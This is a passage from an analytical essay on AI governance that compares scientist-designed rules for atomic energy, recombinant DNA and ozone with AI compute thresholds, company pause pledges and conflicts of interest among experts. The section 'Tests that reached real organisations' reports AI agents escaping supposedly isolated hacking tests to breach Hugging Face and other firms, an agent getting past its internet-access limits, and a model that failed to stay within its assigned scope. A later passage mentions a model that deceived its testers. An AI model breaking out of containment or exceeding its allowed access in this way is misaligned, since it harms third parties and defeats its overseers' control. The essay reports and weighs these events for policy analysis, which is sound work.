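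Even for people who expect little time, small steps can be useful if they make faster action possible later. For example, governments could build and test the tools for pacing AI development that company employees requested in July, and improve them when they fail, before anyone has to decide whether to use them.

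## What happened when scientists designed the rules?

Scientists have helped to write rules for dangerous technologies before, sometimes when nobody knew how large the danger was. Three well-known cases are atomic energy in 1946, genetic engineering in 1975 and the ozone layer in 1987. The table compares them on the same four questions.

| | Atomic energy | Genetic engineering | Ozone layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
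| What did scientists warn of? | A nuclear arms race | New germs escaping from laboratories | Industrial chemicals destroying ozone |
| What did they propose? | An international body to own the dangerous parts of the industry | A pause, then precautions matched to the risk | Limits on the chemicals |
| What did governments adopt? | Nothing | Guidelines tied to research money | A treaty that its members can tighten |
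| How did it turn out? | An arms race | No documented harm to public health, and looser rules | Most of the chemicals gone, and ozone recovering |

### The plan for an atomic authority

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, about a year before the first atomic test, that an arms race could follow the war. That September, two of Roosevelt's science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take much longer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year after the four years Bush and Conant had given but much sooner than Groves expected.

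In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a public electricity and flood-control agency, and three others were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then took the lead in drafting the plan.

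Under the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could do safer work, such as generating power, under licence. The consultants thought inspectors alone couldn't catch cheats. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that they wanted the agency to do advanced research itself, because an agency that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat. They also wanted to spread the agency's plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large lead if the agreement collapsed.

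Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that the five of them had started far apart but agreed on the essentials after a month of studying the facts. They believed other people would have a similar experience. This was too hopeful, because the Soviet government had different interests, which studying the same facts wouldn't change.

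Their clearest mistake was about physics. Oppenheimer had suggested "denaturing" nuclear fuel by adding another isotope (a form of the same element with a different mass) to make the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Twelve days after the report came out, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified this claim in a statement. In the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they said that denaturing alone couldn't make atomic energy safe, because a country could build plants to reverse it and have enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years. They still expected the method to help, but Zaidi and Dafoe say that history has not borne it out.

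President Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch added to the plan swift punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this as his only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe list others, such as a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything, and more room for private mining companies. The Soviet Union answered with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons first and arrange checks afterwards. In the final vote on 31 December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

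A better plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, and a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The case is therefore weak evidence that scientists design bad rules, and better evidence that a detailed design can't produce an agreement the governments don't want. That is also the main doubt about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese treaty.

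The scientists were weak at politics. The diplomat George Kennan thought them as politically innocent as small children, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. But people with more political experience also made serious mistakes. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although his critics pointed out that a veto would mean little once a country had broken the treaty, since the others could go to war anyway. In January 1946, American war planners called for 196 atomic bombs to attack Soviet cities. They didn't know how many existed because the number was secret, and at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

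### Asilomar and the genetic engineers

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. A colleague worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain this was safe, so he put off that part of his research. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Many researchers protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

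About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975, together with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists wanted the research to restart with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution, from ordinary hygiene, such as not eating in the laboratory, to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Biologists would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that safety didn't depend entirely on people following procedures, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments.

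Berg and colleagues admitted that their estimates of the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and wanted strict standards that would change as evidence arrived. They also admitted that molecular biologists don't usually study how bacteria survive in nature, and called for joint research with people who do. Ballantyne gives much the same advice to experts who are outside their own field.

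The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, adopted its own rules in 1977.

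Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reported that biologists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The NIH had relaxed its rules long before. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them.

Berg and Singer conclude that the scientists who had seen no risk were right, and the lack of accidents after the rules were relaxed supports them. If they are right, the guidelines didn't prevent a disaster, because there was none to prevent. Asilomar is often called a success, and it is good evidence that scientists can respond to a false alarm without giving up much and drop the precautions later. But it is much weaker evidence about whether their rules would have contained a real danger.

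The organisers also narrowed the question by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Berg says this was deliberate, because those problems seemed far off and the meeting was short. Biological weapons, at least, were closer than they seemed. Over the following years the Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme, which American rules on laboratory hygiene could not have stopped.

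Other critics object to scientists deciding which questions mattered. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the Asilomar that people remember a "mythic construct" and argues that the public should help decide what kinds of progress it wants. Another critic says that self-regulation eventually made people distrust scientists, in an excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society published for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. That claim is hard to test because people may have many reasons to distrust genetically modified food, for example. Alexander Capron, who attended the conference, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were excited about doing the work. The rules they wrote turned out to be stricter than necessary, though their enthusiasm could have led them to write lax ones.

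Berg himself doubted that the same method would work for later disputes in which people had more money at stake or disagreed about ethics, and both are true of AI. Private investors pay for most frontier training, so no government agency can enforce guidelines on it just by withdrawing research grants.

### Ozone, and a treaty that could change

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but CFCs had many other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, far more than anyone had predicted.

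Scientists identified the problem, and diplomats and companies did most of the bargaining over how to solve it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, opposed controls for years but accepted the need for international limits in 1986. It could develop substitutes, but customers had little reason to buy these more expensive products unless every producer faced the same limits. Developing countries, which used few CFCs, won extra time to comply.

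Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to cut their production and use of CFCs in stages to half of 1986 levels. This was a political compromise, and it was too weak to stop chlorine in the upper atmosphere from rising.

But the negotiators had included a way to correct the numbers. Panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the treaty's members can then tighten the limits on any chemical it already covers. If they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds every member, normally six months after the official notice, as *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* confirms. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country can refuse to ratify.

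The members soon used the procedure. In 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They also changed the voting rule. At first the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the consumption, which favoured rich countries. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires majorities among both the developing countries and the others.

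Countries have now phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the substitutes strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 the treaty's members amended it to cut those too.

Molina and Rowland had to get the chemistry right, but they didn't need to know how to make a treaty acceptable to India and DuPont. The same division of labour might suit AI, though ozone was an easier problem. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were possible, and instruments could measure the damage, whereas no instrument can measure whether an AI treaty has lowered the risk of extinction.

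### Why these cases don't give a success rate

These three cases tell us very little about how often scientists' rules work. Even if they were a random sample and we counted them as two successes and one failure, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 9% to 99%.

These cases aren't a random sample. Historians and scientists write about Asilomar and Montreal because they are famous, and they are famous partly because people think they worked. Nobody has a full list of the rules scientists have proposed, including those that officials ignored or quietly abandoned. It also isn't clear which cases count as successes for rules designed by scientists. Asilomar may not have prevented a real danger, and scientists didn't design most of the Montreal Protocol. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even their detailed history is a single case in which one large shock could have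 changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the result.

### Counting computation

The most widely adopted technical proposal for regulating AI is the compute threshold, which applies legal rules to a model when the computation used to train it reaches a set amount. That computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

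Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training computation. One is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that the training sets. The other is the number of tokens, D, the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice that much work to calculate how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

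training computation ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train. That is under the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by a group that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, academics and policy researchers, suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple trigger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, requiring companies to tell the government about training runs above that size and share their safety test results. It set a lower trigger of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order didn't stop anyone from training a model. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

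The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. In California, SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must meet all of its requirements. Newsom may have been more willing to accept a rough measure in a law that demanded less.

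### How reasoning models weakened the thresholds

A threshold makes sense if models that took more computation to train are generally more capable, as they were in 2023. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

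In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It tends to do better the longer it works, so part of its ability comes from computation spent on inference, the use of a model after training. Producing a token takes about two operations (FLOP) per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore use about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP on a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it reasoned for 50,000 tokens first. None of this computation counts towards the model's training total.

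In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The reasoning training added more, but apparently not enough to reach either.

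Thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary products will exceed a threshold that only the most advanced systems once reached. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Defenders reply that a threshold should only be a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use it to pick out models for closer examination, then use other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. A company can calculate how much compute a model will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

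Defenders can also point out that officials can change the number. The European Commission can amend the threshold and can also bring a model that falls below it under the rules. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. This is a little like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, though the ozone panels could measure chlorine in the atmosphere, and nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is.

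The defence works for rules that ask companies to report or test, because including a harmless model does little damage and officials can add one they missed. It works much less well for a treaty that relies on a computation limit to prevent dangerous training. As with denaturing, the weakness was in the experts' own subject. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that computation was an imperfect guide, but lawmakers can easily adopt a researcher's number without the warning that came with it.

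### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute warned of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best public model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

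No leading company announced that it would comply with the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. The Decoder concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

He had a point, because the letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and OpenAI had not published the model's size. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify but didn't say how to verify it. By contrast, the biologists of 1974 had listed particular experiments, and many of those who asked for the moratorium would otherwise have been doing them. Most of the 2023 signatories weren't in charge of a frontier model. The letter may still have helped to put AI risk on the political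 agenda before the first international AI safety summit that November, but it is hard to separate its influence from that of ChatGPT.

### Promises to stop

Some companies then made conditional promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote policies of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

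These promises were more precise than the 2023 letter. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading companies with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model without the required safeguards, but notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without such safeguards.

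In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. According to Gulf News, the company argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it also had less cautious rivals. The company made the promise when the conditions for acting on it seemed distant and withdrew it as they came closer. In its defence, withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, and a pause by one company might achieve little. If so, governments shouldn't have counted on the promise as a safeguard.

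Mengesha points to experiments in which groups of people had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies don't know what level of capability is dangerous either, and can't be sure how their rivals will respond. He proposes a public registry in which companies would file plans for particular emergencies, perhaps with a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised. The bond would have to be very large to matter to a company that expected to fall behind its rivals.

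### Tests that reached real organisations

Mengesha mainly criticizes company policies for concentrating on preventing accidents and offering little guidance on what to do when prevention fails. He warns that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain everything. If a company ran 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%.

Companies test their models' hacking abilities in closed environments, where an attack should harm nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

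At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. These companies employ some of the best-informed people on what AI models can do. They made mistakes in setting up and monitoring their own safety tests, a much simpler job than designing an international treaty.

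The companies did respond. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to Gulf News. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and published an account of the attack alongside reports from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

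The new controls didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported, and within days the company announced a wider pause. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would stop for a year, when the commercial cost would be much higher. OpenAI acted after its agents had already attacked another company, and it said it would resume the wider training once it was confident in its new safeguards. Berg and his colleagues stopped before anyone was known to have been hurt, and an international conference helped decide when they could start again, whereas OpenAI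 kept that decision for itself.

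## Do money, careers and group loyalty distort expert advice?

OpenAI loses sales every week it keeps a new model off the market, so it has a financial reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Critics suspect that people who warn about AI also have self-interested motives. Some say the warnings advertise AI companies' products. Others say that large companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals, or that wealthy donors have built a community in which worried people get the grants and jobs. Critics often make these charges together, but each accuses different people and needs different evidence.

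### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic and OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public soon. Gulf News reports that some sceptics think frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a version of this called safety-washing, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly before somebody less careful does.

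Elon Musk's statements about AI risk make an exception for his own company, xAI, which brings them close to advertising. According to New Humanist, he warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, but he now says people can trust xAI to develop superintelligence.

Advertising seems unlikely to be the main reason AI executives warn about risk. If it were, they should warn more when they have more to sell. Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, and became more optimistic as the company grew. Companies should also be glad to publish alarming research, yet former OpenAI staff told Transformer that policy, communications and legal teams searched papers for anything unflattering. One said that claims about how good AI would become had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its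 downsides. These accounts are anonymous and come from a single company, but they describe a company more eager to hide dangers than to advertise them.

A warning can be sincere and still help sales. Nobody seems to have measured whether talk of extinction raises an AI company's value, and such talk could easily lower it by encouraging governments to restrict the product. A sales motive is most plausible when an executive speaks vaguely about the enormous power of a future model. It explains much less about warnings from academics and former employees, who have little or nothing to sell.

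### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. In the classic version, large companies support strict rules, such as licences, because small competitors can't afford to comply. Yann LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control so much of the information people see.

In 2023 Altman urged Congress to require licences for companies developing advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only a few companies could meet the requirements. Lewis, in *AI hysteria is out of control*, wrote that such licences were really meant to protect the existing giants. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calling the 2023 statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference".

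People who sincerely warn about AI risk could also help large companies without meaning to. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such campaigners "Baptists". The name comes from American preachers whose campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales helped bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 to look for evidence of regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts they interviewed came from government, universities and think tanks, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all, while attempts to affect competition came up in only three interviews. Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy yet.

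Later research also suggests that companies mainly want weaker rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped how the industry influences governments. The most common messages were complaints about red tape and claims that regulation stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

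California's SB 1047 would have covered only very expensive models, so companies that wanted protection from small rivals had a reason to support it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but only after legislators had made changes it asked for. Some investors in start-ups also opposed the bill because they feared it would discourage large companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and build on. A rule can therefore hurt small companies even if it doesn't apply to them.

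The interviews are now more than two years old, and one of the reasons the experts gave no longer applies. An expert said companies weren't trying to keep rivals out because they hadn't yet made AI commercially successful, but they now have much more to protect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, unlike the rest of the industry, wants the government to vet advanced systems before release. Vetting would cost Anthropic money, but it might also make it harder for a small company to catch up. His proposal deserves scrutiny for that reason, though Anthropic would have the same interest if the danger were real.

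Companies can also influence a law without asking for a licence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about AI ask the companies they are trying to regulate for advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than officials do. This is a problem for any government that relies on company experts, whether those experts are warning or reassuring it.

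### Donors and their community

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics research team, is a prominent critic of effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she argued that the movement had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving AI research in a harmful direction.

The following year, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows worked through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon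 fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that year to RAND, and $97 million since 2019 to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. It also had close ties to the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and promised to put any profit into his philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president.

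Horizon said it didn't screen fellows for belief in long-term AI risks or pursue particular policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests at least that the programme wasn't partisan. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. People interested in these risks often, but not always, believe they are serious.

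If a donor funds people who are already worried about AI, and they train and hire others like themselves, the number of worried experts will grow even if everyone is honest and the donor never tells anyone what to say. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread ideas within the AI safety community. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked on the research, adds that members of the community have taken jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults one person from each may therefore mistake their views for three independent opinions.

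Personal loyalty could make this worse. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers often live with, date and work with one another in a few cities, which makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth. Loyalty to a company can also affect advice, but it doesn't always make people more afraid of AI. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead with AI development.

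Most of the authors surveyed by AI Impacts have no obvious connection to these donors, yet many of them are worried about AI, even after a generous allowance for non-response. That would be unlikely if the network were the main source of worry. The safety leaders gave higher estimates than those authors, as we would expect if the charge were true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to go into AI safety.

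The University of Fribourg's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and his team of 81 papers on existential risk from AI. The team found bold claims, often unsupported, including speculative calculations of when disaster would become unavoidable. One might expect this in a field whose members seldom challenge each other. But the review doesn't show that donors caused the problem, and all 81 papers had passed peer review, so more peer review might not solve it.

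Donors who worry about AI have also paid for much of the evidence on expert opinion. AI Impacts is one example. Another is the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament and has received major funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND received the grants described above.

Sceptics still quote the low estimate of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in the tournament these donors funded, so the money is more likely to have affected which questions researchers asked than what answers they got. A donor who fears extinction will pay for surveys about extinction, and politicians may then hear more about that danger than about others that nobody paid to study.

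The donors' influence may be shrinking. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, whose author worries about relying on one donor, says that foundations outside effective altruism have begun to pay for similar work. But Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has still granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a magazine that published its criticism even though Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

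### What sceptics have to gain

Many opponents of regulation have interests at least as large. LeCun's former employer, Meta, had built its AI strategy around open models, which a licensing system could have made harder to release. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, because the accusations serve the accusers' interests. They cite LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen as examples. Peter Thiel, who warned early that fear could lead to too much regulation, has invested in AI companies including OpenAI, according to New Humanist. Jensen Huang, who has called talk of doom harmful, runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI.

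Opponents of regulation have also spent heavily on politics. In 2023 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, said it would donate to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026.

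AI companies have paid for government advisers too. In late 2023, six AI fellows went to work in the Senate through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had suggested the programme. Much like Horizon, the association said its corporate donors had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Horizon itself contributed $150,000, so critics can't neatly divide the money between industry and people worried about AI risk.

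Industry can also gain influence by flattering experts. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside specialists as outdated and praised "builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to fear it. These executives were appealing to expert authority, which they object to when their opponents do it.

Some sceptics, such as Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor, are academics with no obvious financial stake, but academics also have career interests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who studies the harms of current AI, told Politico that Congress might act on technology only once before losing interest. If he is right, researchers who study discrimination by AI and those who study extinction are competing for the same opportunity, and both have a professional reason to say their own subject is more urgent.

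### How much to discount a warning

An expert's stake in the outcome doesn't make their argument wrong. LeCun's claim that licences would concentrate power would be equally strong or weak if he had never worked for Meta. A legislator can assess it by asking who could afford a licence and who would control the remaining companies. If Evan Hubinger describes an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, other researchers can repeat it. Interests still matter a little here, because a company can choose which experiments to publish.

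Money, careers and group loyalty matter much more when an expert gives a judgment without the reasoning behind it. A listener can't check Hubinger's "more than 10%" step by step, so its value as evidence depends on how likely he would be to say it if the danger weren't real.

Suppose an expert would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if a danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For a legislator who had put the chance of danger at 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, or a chance of about 14%, so the warning is only weak evidence of danger.

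Silence from the same expert would be more informative. The expert would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence would divide the odds of danger by four and lower its probability from 10% to about 3%. For the same reason, a warning from somebody who usually dismisses such dangers should count for more than one from somebody who warns about everything.

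The calculation works the same way for sceptics. If an expert at a chip company would say "there is no danger" with probability 0.9 when that is true and 0.6 when it is false, the reassurance multiplies the odds of danger by two-thirds. A legislator who heard both experts, and thought their errors were independent, would return to a 10% estimate of the probability of danger.

Ten independent warnings, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would together multiply them by about 58 and raise the probability from 10% to 87%. But if nine of the experts had adopted the tenth's view, the ten warnings would be worth little more than one. The donor network charge is therefore more serious than it first appears, because it casts doubt on how many of the opinions are independent as well as on each expert's honesty.

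### Warnings that cost something

Some people have warned about AI at their own expense. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. He still has a financial interest in AI companies because he owns shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them.

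Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up less money by leaving Google in 2023 than someone earlier in their career would have, because he was 75 and had worked there for ten years. But he also said that part of him regretted his life's work, which must have been hard for a scientist to admit.

Sceptics can also have something to lose by speaking openly. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a researcher in Washington who thought policymakers had skipped the question of whether AI posed an existential risk at all, but who would speak only anonymously for fear of losing funding. That researcher deserves as much credit for sincerity as Coxon.

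When people make a sacrifice to say something, that is good evidence that they believe it, but only weak evidence that it is true. In 2011 a retired New York transport worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that the world would end on 21 May. The spending left no reasonable doubt that he believed the prediction, which turned out to be false.

In the earlier example, the expert warns with probability 0.9 when a danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't. Those probabilities could arise whether or not the expert is sincere. Perhaps the expert becomes worried 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, but also issues a warning half the time when not worried, because warnings help the company. The probabilities of a warning are then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Or the expert may always be honest but belong to a group that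 worries too easily.

| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Odds multiplied by | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good judgment, sometimes insincere | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Good judgment, always sincere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Poor judgment, always sincere | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |

Proof of sincerity moves an expert from the first row to the second, but doesn't move an expert out of the third. Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence against the charge that warnings are advertisements, but weak evidence against the charge of groupthink, since he spent three years at companies where many colleagues shared his fear.

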